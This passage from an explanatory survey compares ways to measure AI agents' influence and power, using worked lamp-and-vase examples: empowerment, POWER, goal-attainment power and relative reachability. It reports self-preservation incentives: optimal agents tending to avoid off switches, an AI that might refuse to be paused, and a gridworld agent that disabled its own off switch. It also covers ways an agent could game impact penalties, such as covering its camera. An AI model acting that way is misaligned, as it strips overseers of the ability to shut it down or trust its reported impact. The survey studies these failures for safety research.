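The formula takes a maximum because mutual information depends on how often the agent tries each action. If the agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to use the lamp switch that works only half the time, the mutual information is 0.31 bits. Using the switch 40% of the time gives the maximum, 0.32 bits, which is the empowerment of an agent that can only toggle the switch or wait. The 40% is used only to calculate this maximum, not to predict or recommend what the agent does. A robot that never touches the switch has the same empowerment as one that uses it all day. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller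 and studying the "empty shell" of its body.

### Counting outcomes

If every action has exactly one result, the actions determine the final reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of that reading. Entropy is highest when all possible readings are equally likely. Salge and colleagues conclude that empowerment in such a world is the base-2 logarithm of the number of readings the agent can bring about.

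In the lamp-and-vase room, the agent can reach three different states in one step, so its one-step empowerment at the start is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In two steps it can reach all four states, so its empowerment rises to 2 bits and stays there for any larger number of steps. Once the vase is broken, the agent controls only the lamp, and its empowerment is 1 bit for any number of steps.

These scores assume that the agent can see both objects. If it can't see the vase, smashing it looks the same as doing nothing, and the agent's empowerment is 1 bit both before and after the vase breaks. Klyubin and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a quantity that an organism could work out from its own senses. This is a serious gap in a safety metric, but a designer can close it by using the whole state in the calculation instead of the agent's sensor readings.

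In a noisy world, counting outcomes isn't enough, so researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to estimate empowerment. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence, it calculates d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that sequence's outcomes and the average outcomes of all sequences. It then multiplies the sequence's probability by 2ᵈ, which favours sequences with distinctive outcomes, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It keeps recalculating d and updating the probabilities until the average of d, the estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

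When the vase is already broken, the algorithm needs only one round. Doing nothing, toggling and smashing each start with a probability of 1/3. Smashing now has no effect, so the lamp stays as it is two-thirds of the time. That makes d equal to log₂(3/2) = 0.58 for doing nothing and for smashing, and log₂ 3 = 1.58 for toggling. The average is 0.92 bits. After multiplying and rescaling, toggling has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. The lamp now changes half the time, d is 1 for every action, and the estimate settles at 1 bit, the same as it would be without the smashing action.

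The computation grows quickly with the number of steps, since three actions make about 3.5 billion sequences of length 20. If the state is continuous, each d is an integral over all states, and *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) identifies evaluating this integral as the remaining difficulty. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* reduces the computation by sampling, but its method is for worlds without noise.

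### A box and a pole

In one of the 2005 experiments, an agent on an endless grid moves one square or stays where it is at each step. It can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere on the grid. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. A box that the agent couldn't move blocked its way and lowered its empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits when the agent was next to it. A box that it could push raised its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose among about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent couldn't see the pushable box, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere.

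The measure thus detected an object that the agent could manipulate, although the formula contains nothing about boxes. This generality makes empowerment attractive for safety, where the hope is to cover objects that the designers didn't think of.

The 2008 paper tests what an agent does when it tries to increase its empowerment. The agent can push a cart carrying a hinged pole left or right with 10 newtons of force. To calculate empowerment in a given situation, the researchers simulated all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and recorded the pole's final angle in one of 101 bins. They repeated this from 625 slightly different starting states because small differences in the starting position matter a lot. If the pole leaned too far, it fell whatever the agent did, and empowerment was 0.

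The controller considered both pushes and chose the one that led to the state with more empowerment. It balanced the pole, though its only instruction was to maximize empowerment. A pole that is leaning but swinging back towards the vertical can have 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one, but the agent can't get into those states by itself.

The result shows that empowerment follows control closely in a world where losing control means falling over. It is less informative about tasks in which the desired outcome leaves few options open. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximizing empowerment won't seek a goal state where its empowerment is low.

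### Choosing before and after looking

All these scores are open-loop, meaning the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing anything along the way. A closed-loop version lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen. With the two-switch lamp, an agent that sets its switch without looking at the other one has an empowerment of 0 over the lamp, while an agent that can look first has 1 bit. An open-loop score could therefore make an agent seem harmless when it could have influence by looking before it acts.

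Salge and colleagues expected the closed-loop version to make little difference in most cases and to cost far more to compute. Abel and colleagues consider it the better starting point. Their approach follows earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy and uses directed information, which adds up what the actions so far reveal about each new observation, given the earlier observations:

I(A₁; S₁) + I(A₁, A₂; S₂ | S₁) + … + I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

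This sum covers everything the agent sees along the way, whereas the original definition covers only the last reading. The two can give different results even in a world without noise. Suppose one agent can enter any of four rooms, each of which locks behind it for good, while a second agent can move freely among the same four rooms. Both can end up in any of the four after any number of steps, so both have 2 bits of empowerment under the original definition. When whole paths are counted, the first agent still has 2 bits, but the second gains 2 bits with every step.

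*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that proposed empowerment measures don't capture how present actions affect future choices. It suggests that measuring whole paths might help, but favors a measure based on the value an agent can obtain. In the lamp-and-vase room, counting paths over ten steps gives a score of 12.6 bits with the vase intact and 10 bits with it broken, so most of the agent's apparent control consists of different ways to switch a lamp on and off.

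### A comparison between actions

These formulas compare the agent's possible actions, including doing nothing, with one another, but not with the agent's absence. Suppose a heavy robot breaks down in front of a fire exit. No command changes what it does, so its empowerment is 0, although people could get out if it weren't there. Empowerment is also 0 for a robot whose every available action smashes the vase, because the robot can't choose whether the vase breaks.

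Because empowerment doesn't use a baseline, it avoids several earlier problems, such as having to decide whether the operators would have switched on a second AI or what a car would do if its driver vanished. It also handles butterfly effects fairly well, as long as the calculation averages over disturbances the agent can't predict.

Redundancy is still a problem. If a second robot is going to smash the vase in the next step whatever the agent does, the agent controls only the lamp, and its empowerment over that step falls from 1.58 bits to 1. Its empowerment also falls to 1 bit if the second robot is a backup that smashes the vase only when the agent doesn't. An agent that smashes the vase itself then scores no higher than one that couldn't have touched it.

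### One bit for a million homes

To work as a safety metric, empowerment would have to reflect how much an agent could change, but Amodei and colleagues argue that it measures precision of control instead. In their example, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only 1 bit of empowerment, the same as an ordinary light switch. A dimmer with 1,024 distinguishable settings gives 10 bits.

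The second example has the opposite problem. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, each sequence of actions produces different notes, so the agent has the maximum possible empowerment even if it affects nothing else. In the lamp-and-vase room, ten steps allow 59,049 sequences. If the description of the room includes the notes, ten-step empowerment rises from 2 bits to 15.8. An overseer's log of an AI's actions would have the same effect. Unless the designer leaves the log out of the description, careful monitoring gives every AI its maximum score, which makes the measure trivial.

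Useless control can also outweigh useful control. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case in which a person wants one of four things and has three steps to get it. A robot can either help or block all four goals and give the person a board of seven switches that affect none of them. At each step the person can flip one of the seven switches or leave them all alone, so the board provides 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Real help provides only 3.70 bits, although with it the person can reach any of the four goals. Adding more switches or more steps makes the gap as large as one likes. (The same paper proves inequalities that link empowerment to the ability to attain goals.)

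Very low scores are more informative. If an agent's empowerment is 0.01 bits, Pinsker's inequality implies that switching from one action to another can't change the probability of any event in the description by more than about 12 percentage points. When one of the actions is to do nothing, this also limits how much any other action can change those probabilities compared with doing nothing. But the limit loosens quickly as the score rises. By 1 bit it no longer rules anything out, as in the power button example, and almost any useful machine has more than 1 bit.

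### What counts as one action

Empowerment also depends on how the designer divides the agent's behaviour into actions. With n steps and k actions to choose from at each, the score can't be higher than n × log₂ k. Identical actions make no difference, as the Blahut–Arimoto example showed, but other choices change the score even when the robot can do the same things. Suppose smashing the vase takes two steps, raising the hammer and then swinging it. If the description of the room leaves out the hammer's position, one-step empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1 and doesn't reflect the danger to the vase. If the designer instead adds a single action that both toggles the lamp and smashes the vase, one-step empowerment rises to 2 bits.

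A second paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from 2005, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, shows how much empowerment depends on the available actions. An agent on a grid has a sensor with 16 possible readings that indicate roughly which direction a signal is coming from. The researchers used simulated evolution to find the set of up to ten actions that gave the highest four-step empowerment. When each action could move the agent no more than four squares in each direction, an agent that started 20 squares from the source got 2.81 bits. When longer jumps were allowed, it reached 4 bits, the most that 16 readings can carry, with four actions.

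A longer jump is a real new ability, so the higher score is justified here. But the score would also rise if a designer merely relabelled "walk ten squares east" as one action. Comparing two agents fairly requires at least giving them equal time and describing their actions at the same level of detail. This is hard for a robot arm and a program that sends emails, and a language model's action might be a single word or a whole project.

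The choice of n creates a similar difficulty. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* objects that this choice ignores the agent's discount factor, so the measure may cover a much shorter period than the agent plans for. If the agent plans over a year and its overseers compute empowerment over ten steps, the score omits anything the agent could do after the tenth step.

### Swapping one option for another

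One could use empowerment to detect lost options by penalizing an agent when it has less empowerment than it would in the baseline. This would again require choosing a baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues found a problem that no baseline solves. In a world without noise, empowerment depends only on how many outcomes the agent can reach, not on which ones. The agent could therefore lose access to one state and gain access to another without changing its empowerment. In their example, the agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Its empowerment could stay the same, in which case it would receive no penalty for destroying the vase.

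Suppose, for example, that the agent in the room with the lamp smashes the vase, then plugs in a second lamp. It can now produce four combinations of lit and unlit lamps, so its two-step empowerment is still 2 bits. A penalty on lost empowerment would be zero, even though the vase is broken.

This objection also applies when empowerment is reported as a number. An overseer who sees empowerment stay at 2 bits can't tell whether nothing has happened or the agent has exchanged every option it had for a new one. Krakovna and colleagues repeated the argument in 2020 and still didn't know how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoided these problems.

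### Rewarding less of it, or more

As Amodei and colleagues warned, minimizing empowerment gives the agent in the room a reason to smash the vase. Smashing it lowers one-step empowerment from 1.58 bits to 1, which reduces the penalty by 0.58β at every later step, where β is the penalty's weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total reduction is about 5.8β. If the score depends on the agent's own sensors, the agent can lower it more easily by covering the camera. Its empowerment is then zero because its actions no longer affect what it sees, but it can still do as much damage as before.

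An agent that maximizes empowerment would leave the vase alone, and Krakovna and colleagues agree that it would tend to avoid irreversible damage. But it would also have a reason to interfere with people, such as by stopping someone from eating the sushi, because every dish eaten removes an option.

An agent that maximizes empowerment would also have reasons to collect tools and keys, and to stay switched on. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a creature with no better idea of what to do should choose "higher status, more power, money and control". Their formula gives a dead agent an empowerment of zero, and Salge and colleagues describe the resulting aversion to death as natural. That aversion is sensible in an animal but would be alarming in an AI that people need to be able to shut down. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* uses empowerment to make an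 agent restructure its surroundings. The changes depend on the agent's body as well as on the environment, so a room arranged to suit a robot's reach may not suit the people who live in it.

### What defenders reply

The inventors of empowerment can fairly answer that they never meant it to measure harm. They wanted one formula that very different creatures could use to decide which situations to prefer, which ruled out a score that depended on what people value. Even Amodei and colleagues treat empowerment's failures as a reason to look for variants. They were impressed that such a simple formula could capture a very general notion of influence.

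*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests one such variant, which would minimize only the "destructive" component of empowerment. Roughly, this component measures how much information the agent's actions carry about the loss of information or value between the present state and a future one. The proposal has no worked-out formula, and it may not remove the bad incentive. If the score still covers everything the agent could destroy, an intact vase raises the score, and the agent could lower it by smashing the vase.

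Reporting an agent's empowerment without training on it avoids these incentives, and a sudden rise, like the one near the pushable box, could alert an overseer. But gaining control of a light switch would raise the score as much as gaining control of the button that cuts the power.

Other defenders apply the measure to people. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 to replace Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics with three rules based on empowerment. One of them requires the robot to keep a human's empowerment high. A robot that followed only this rule might still prefer the board of useless switches. Heitzig and Potham therefore also aim to protect human power, but they measure that power by the goals people could attain. An AI pursuing their objective could still have bad incentives, and they acknowledge that it might sometimes refuse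 to let people pause it.

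## Is power the ability to attain many goals?

In the example of the useless switches, a person's empowerment was highest when they could get nothing they wanted. One remedy is to define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which philosophers call the dispositional view. Several researchers have proposed numerical measures based on this idea. They all have to choose which goals to include and how to combine the results, and most of their disagreements are about those choices.

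### An average over reward functions

Alexander Turner and four colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, represent each possible goal by a reward function. They start from a probability distribution over reward functions and define the POWER of a state (always in capitals) as how well an agent could do from there on average, if it followed the best policy for whichever reward function it had:

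POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V_R(s), the value of s, is the total discounted reward from s under the best policy for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the rest into a weighted average reward per step.

Suppose each of the four states in the lamp-and-vase room has an independent random reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose also that γ is close to 1, so short delays barely reduce the agent's return. While the vase is intact, the agent can go to whichever state has the highest reward and stay there. The largest of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average, so the agent's POWER is 4/5. Once the vase is broken, the agent can reach only two states, and its POWER falls to 2/3.

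With these random rewards, POWER has some of the same weaknesses as empowerment. If the agent smashes the vase and plugs in a second lamp, it has four states to choose from again, and its POWER returns to 4/5. POWER is 2/3 both in a world with one light switch and in a world with one button that cuts off electricity to a million homes. An agent penalized for its own POWER would also have a reason to smash the vase.

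A better distribution would remove the first two problems, since reward functions can give some states much higher values than others. But somebody has to choose the distribution, and the table shows how much depends on that choice.

| Distribution of rewards | POWER, vase intact | POWER, vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each of the four states | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Random, but dependent only on the lamp | 2/3 | 2/3 |
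| Random while the vase is intact, zero once it breaks | 2/3 | 0 |
| Independent, with ten possible arrangements of the broken pieces | 22/23 | 20/21 |

In the last row, the agent can sweep the pieces into any of ten arrangements, and each counts as a different state in the description of the room. Breaking the vase then reduces POWER by only 0.004, compared with 0.13 in the first row.

### What the theorems show

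Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward is for being shut down, an agent that has been shut down has as much POWER as any agent can. Their theorems therefore compare each distribution with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states.

Suppose one state in the room has a reward of 1 and the other three have 0. This reward function has four permutations, one for each state that could have the 1. If the 1 is on either state with an intact vase, the agent has more POWER at the start, when the lamp is off and the vase intact, than just after smashing the vase. If the 1 is on "off, broken", its POWER is the same at both points. If the 1 is on "on, broken", the agent has more POWER after the smash, because it is then one step closer to that state. POWER is therefore higher before the smash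 in two permutations, higher after it in one and equal in one.

The general theorem applies to any two states, A and B, where the futures available from A include a copy of those available from B, possibly with some states swapped for others. Whatever the original distribution, at least as many of its permutations give A more POWER than B as give B more POWER than A.

A related theorem is about how agents behave. Suppose the room also has an off switch, which puts the agent in a fifth state that it can never leave. With γ close to 1, the agent goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. If the five rewards are all different, there are 120 ways to assign them, and the off state gets the highest reward in only 24. In the other 96, the agent avoids the switch. Turner and colleagues make the same point about the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while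 staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so avoiding the ghosts is optimal under most reward functions.

A state can have more POWER than another even if most agents would choose the other, because POWER is an average and a few reward functions that make the state much more valuable can raise it. Agents may also smash the vase even though this reduces their POWER. In the original room, smashing it is the best first move for three in eight random reward functions, and half of all such functions lead the agent to smash it eventually, because half of the states contain a broken vase.

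### Does the distribution do all the work?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent pursues the rewards it actually has, not permutations of them. If an agent has one of the 24 assignments in which being switched off is best, it will switch itself off, and the other 96 don't affect what it does. To predict what a real AI will do, one would have to argue that training resembles drawing one of the 120 at random. Turner and colleagues admit in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. But they say that designers try to write good reward functions and may still find it hard to write ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

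Thorstad also imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go, designers could easily make them harmless. But if real agents would see little difference between one Dreamland state and another, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour, and the result about the off switch also depends on counting states.

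Dreamland is also a problem for POWER as a measure. With independent random rewards, an agent locked in a Dreamland of 99 states has a POWER of 0.99, more than the 0.8 it would have if free to act in the original room. The last row of the table shows the same dependence on description.

Another complaint is that the theorems assume optimal policies, which real systems rarely have. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends them to any decision procedure that is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. It also proves that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. This answers the complaint about optimality but not Thorstad's main objection, because the results count parameter settings without showing which ones training would produce.

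Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney argues that existing theorems assume too much about how agents value outcomes and what situations they face, and instead models agents that care only about the final outcome. An agent's options are the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. Tarsney proves that, under this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

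Suppose that several steps remain in the room and only the final state matters. Keeping the vase intact for now gives the agent every lottery it would have after smashing it, plus others. Half of all random agents have a favourite state with an intact vase, so they won't smash it. The other half lose nothing whether they smash it now or wait. If they decide by coin toss, three quarters of all agents will leave the vase alone at first.

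A stronger theorem applies when the more powerful position lets an agent take any lottery available in the weaker one and shift a little probability in whichever direction it likes. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another will then choose the more powerful position, so the result no longer depends on how likely each goal is. Money or computing power might come close to meeting this condition, if they help with almost anything.

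But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither theorem applies. Tarsney shows that comparing such options by relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, can fail to predict anything. Suppose one option gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If X and Y swap names, the second option includes the first plus another lottery. Yet an agent will choose the second option only if it prefers Y to X, which is true of half of all random agents. The additional lottery only helps agents that would have chosen that option anyway. Tarsney concludes that these results predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost anything gives up very little to gain that power.

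Oberman cites Thorstad and Tarsney for the view that the theorems' conclusions come from the assumed distribution of goals. This fits Thorstad better than Tarsney, who also uses random goals but tries to prove as much as possible without specifying their distribution.

### An ordering without a distribution

Oberman's own approach avoids distributions over goals entirely. It sets four conditions for measuring power between a person and an AI adviser:

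- The measure must not depend on a distribution over reward functions.
- It must capture steering and not luck. What counts is the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the outcomes would be anyway.
- The adviser's power must be zero if its messages have no effect, and must equal that of an agent acting directly if the person follows every message.
- The measure must support a single figure for loss, comparing what the person could attain at the start with what they attain now.

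POWER fails the first two conditions. An agent that has shut down controls nothing, but with independent random rewards its POWER is still 1/2, the average value of a single random reward. Empowerment fails the last condition because we can't tell from a loss of 3 bits what the person can no longer get.

Oberman begins with an ordering that needs no distribution. Each state has a set of futures that the agent could bring about from there, summarized as before by the discounted time spent in each state and action. State x gives at least as much power as state y if x's set contains y's set. Equivalently, the best value from x is at least as high as the best value from y under every utility function. POWER, empowerment and similar scores can differ only in how they rank pairs that this ordering leaves unranked.

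Many pairs are unranked because a single utility function is enough to prevent a ranking. Someone who wants only a lit lamp beside a broken vase can get it one step sooner if the vase is already broken, so the definition doesn't rank having an intact vase as more powerful. It never ranks two different states of the same world, because someone who values only being in state y is always better off starting there.

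The ordering is more useful for comparing the same state under different conditions. If an overseer removes the agent's ability to toggle the lamp and changes nothing else, every future that remains was available before, so the agent's power can't have increased. Oberman uses the ordering this way to compare a person's position when they follow an adviser more or less often.

Oberman turns the ordering into a number by adding the person's own utility function. This replaces the distribution over goals with a single known goal, which is reasonable for someone who knows what they want but less helpful for measuring the power of an AI whose goals nobody knows.

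### How many goals could a person attain?

Heitzig and Potham consider many possible goals but replace reward functions with conditions that a person either attains or doesn't. A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which the lamp is on. The person's capability for that goal, C(s, g), is 1 if s is already in the set. Otherwise it is γ times the expected capability after the next step, or 0 if no steps remain. Capability is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. The person's power is:

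I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum covers every candidate goal, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. A person who can attain any one of k goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so 2^I is the effective number of goals they can attain.

Suppose a person is in the lamp-and-vase room, each of the four states is a goal, γ is 0.9 and ζ is 2. At the start, the person's capability is 1 for the present state, 0.9 for each of the two states one step away, and 0.81 for the state two steps away. The squares add up to about 3.28, so the person's power is 1.71 bits. After the vase breaks, the sum is 1.81 and the power falls to 0.86 bits.

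Capability depends on a model of what the person would actually do to pursue each goal, so a lamp switch they would never find adds nothing to their power. POWER and empowerment would both count the switch, because they assume that the agent makes the best use of whatever is available.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. The first few require that every goal counts equally, that more capability always means more power, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together with an independence condition, these imply that power must depend on a sum of some function of the capabilities. Two further axioms imply that this function raises each capability to an exponent above 1. One requires that delaying every goal equally does not change which of two situations gives more power, and the other requires that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable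 one increases power. The logarithm comes from requiring power to add up across two games that don't affect each other.

Setting the exponent ζ above 1 expresses a preference for reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, which have four possible outcomes between them. With ζ = 1, both people have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the sum for the coin tosses is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which corresponds to 0 bits. However, ζ = 2 also gives a person with a 90% chance at one goal and a 10% chance at another more power than a person with a 50% chance at each, which seems less obviously right.

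The list of goals now matters as much as the distribution of rewards did for POWER. If γ is close to 1 and each of the four states is a goal, breaking the vase reduces the person's power by 1 bit. If each of the ten arrangements of broken pieces is a separate goal for each position of the lamp, the list has 22 goals and the loss is only 0.14 bits. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. Such a list would probably exclude arrangements of broken china, but the score would depend on how well those models represent what people want.

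### From attaining goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals and pursues it for a fixed number of steps, while an observer who doesn't know the goal watches what happens. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states, or how much the observer learns about what the person was trying to do. They prove that:

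floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

The floor assumes that no sequence of states can satisfy two goals. The observer can then guess that the person wanted whichever goal came about. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, and a standard result called Fano's inequality gives the least information the observer must have gained. With N goals and an error rate of at most e, where e is no higher than for random guessing, the floor is:

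log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, and the person's power gives the limit on the error rate, e = 1 − 2^I/N. For four goals that the person attains 90% of the time, with no discounting and ζ = 1, the lower bound is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2.

The goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The observer therefore can't learn more about the goal than the person's actions convey to the sequence of states, which gives the second inequality. Some of what the actions convey may have nothing to do with the goal, for example if the person presses buttons at random. The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over every way of choosing actions, including the way the person actually chooses them. (This is the closed-loop version of empowerment, applied to whole paths.)

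The chain implies that if a person's empowerment is zero, the floor is zero too, so on average they attain their goals no more than one time in N. High empowerment doesn't guarantee that they do better than this. With the board of useless switches, the person had high empowerment but goal revelation was zero, whereas real help raised it to 2 bits, the maximum for four goals.

High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a person wants one of two things and presses the button for it. The machine delivers the right thing 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way whichever button they pressed. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is 0.53. If somebody then swaps the wires behind the buttons, the person always gets either the wrong thing or a failure. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted, so goal revelation stays at 0.9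 bits, but the floor falls to zero because the person never gets it.

Swapping the wires doesn't change empowerment, because the buttons still control the outcome just as precisely. It wouldn't change POWER either, since the best policy is to press the other button. Only the measure based on the person's expected behaviour reflects the problem, and it wouldn't if the person were expected to notice the swap and adapt.

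Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated how often the measures agree in random environments that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, all of which were goals. The probability of each outcome after each action was random, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

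The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. Near misses were also common. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Empowerment and the floor ranked about 79% of all pairs of states within an environment in the same order.

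Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, so it may be lower in realistic settings. As the researchers point out, the simulations also left out both failures above. Every outcome was something the person might want, so there were no useless switches, and each action led to the outcomes the person expected. Introducing either problem could reduce agreement to zero.

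## Can influence be measured by what becomes unreachable?

An agent that smashes the vase and then plugs in a second lamp has as much empowerment and POWER as before, because each measure reduces all the agent's options to one total. We can detect the swap by comparing, for each possible state of the world, how easily the agent can reach it now with how easily the agent could have reached it from the baseline.

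The reachability of state y from state x is the value of the best policy for an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching y and nothing for anything else:

R(x; y) = max over all policies of the average of γᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, delay does not lower reachability, which becomes the highest probability of ever getting to y. In the lamp-and-vase room, this undiscounted version is always 0 or 1.

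### One vase or a hundred

The simplest measure of this kind is unreachability, which is 1 − R(actual state; baseline state). Without discounting, toggling the lamp scores 0 because the agent can toggle it back, and smashing the vase scores 1. This ranks the vase above the lamp without anyone specifying that vases matter more. But 1 is also the maximum, so once the agent has broken one vase, breaking ninety-nine more doesn't raise the score.

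Many ordinary tasks require an irreversible act, after which unreachability no longer distinguishes small effects from large ones. A robot making an omelette can't return to the starting state once it breaks the first egg, so the score stays at 1 whether it finishes cooking or sets the kitchen on fire. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this a "what the hell effect". Replacing the penalty with a strict rule against irreversible acts wouldn't help, because the robot could then never make an omelette.

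### Averaging over every state

Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which considers every state instead of only the baseline one. It is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

relative reachability = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

Taking the maximum with 0 keeps states that have become easier to reach from offsetting the losses. The table shows how to calculate the sum for the room, with γ = 0.9 and the starting state as the baseline.

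| State to reach | From the baseline | After toggling | Loss | After smashing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| on, intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| off, broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| on, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average loss | | | 0.0475 | | 0.475 |

With discounting, even a reversible change gets a small penalty, because the agent is now one step further from any state with the lamp off. Without discounting, toggling the lamp scores 0 and smashing the vase scores 1/2, since two of the four states have become unreachable. The two versions differ more if the agent can repair the damage slowly. If it could mend the vase in ten steps, the undiscounted score for smashing it would drop to 0, but the discounted score would still be 0.31.

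Relative reachability also detects swaps. The same paper gives an example with two vases that nobody can mend. The second vase would have broken, but the agent saves it and breaks the first instead. Two states are reachable whether or not the agent intervenes, so empowerment is the same. Relative reachability is 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach one of the four states, the one in which only the second vase is broken.

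The score grows with the number of broken vases but soon levels off. In a room with a hundred vases, each one that breaks halves the number of reachable states. Breaking one vase scores 1/2, two score 3/4 and ten score 0.999, so the other ninety together add less than 0.001. With the stepwise baseline, which penalizes each act separately, the penalty is 1/2 for the first vase and about 0.001 for the tenth. An agent that has already done some damage therefore has little reason to avoid doing more, which is a gradual version of the problem that relative reachability was meant to solve.

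There are at least two ways to keep the penalty from shrinking. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) compares the future states that are possible after a change with those that were possible just before it, so the penalty for breaking each vase would be 1/2. Alternatively, the measure could track sets of states, as Krakovna mentioned on AXRP. If it counts sets such as "vase 1 is intact" and "vase 2 is intact", the penalty for breaking each vase is 1/100, but someone has to choose which sets to count.

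Marklund and colleagues face a similar problem in defining catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than they would be without the robot, but this is hardly a catastrophe. They measure how catastrophic an outcome is by its value instead of counting states. Their scale runs from the value of the world without the agent down to the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want.

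### A box in a corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested whether the difference between the two measures affects an agent's behavior. They used a small world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box but can't pull it. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. The hidden performance score subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall.

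Neither route lets the agent restore the starting state. Even if it pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes, so the agent took the shorter one and trapped the box. This happened with all three baselines, at every penalty weight the researchers tried. Relative reachability passed with all three baselines, because trapping the box in the corner cuts off every state where the box is elsewhere.

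The result supports the idea that reversibility comes in degrees. On AXRP, Krakovna compared a box in a corner, which can't move at all, with one against a wall, which can still move in some directions. However, the experiment used one small world in which every route to the goal is irreversible, so we can't infer from it how often the weakness of unreachability would matter elsewhere.

A less encouraging test gave the agent the chance to disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. This is probably because staying on gives the agent more options than it would have had in the baseline, and a measure of losses ignores gains. Such a measure would also give a score of 0 to an agent that built itself a new way to cut off a city's power, as long as every old state remained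 reachable. Counting gains fixes this problem, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can also discourage the agent from making changes that people want.

### Keeping future tasks possible

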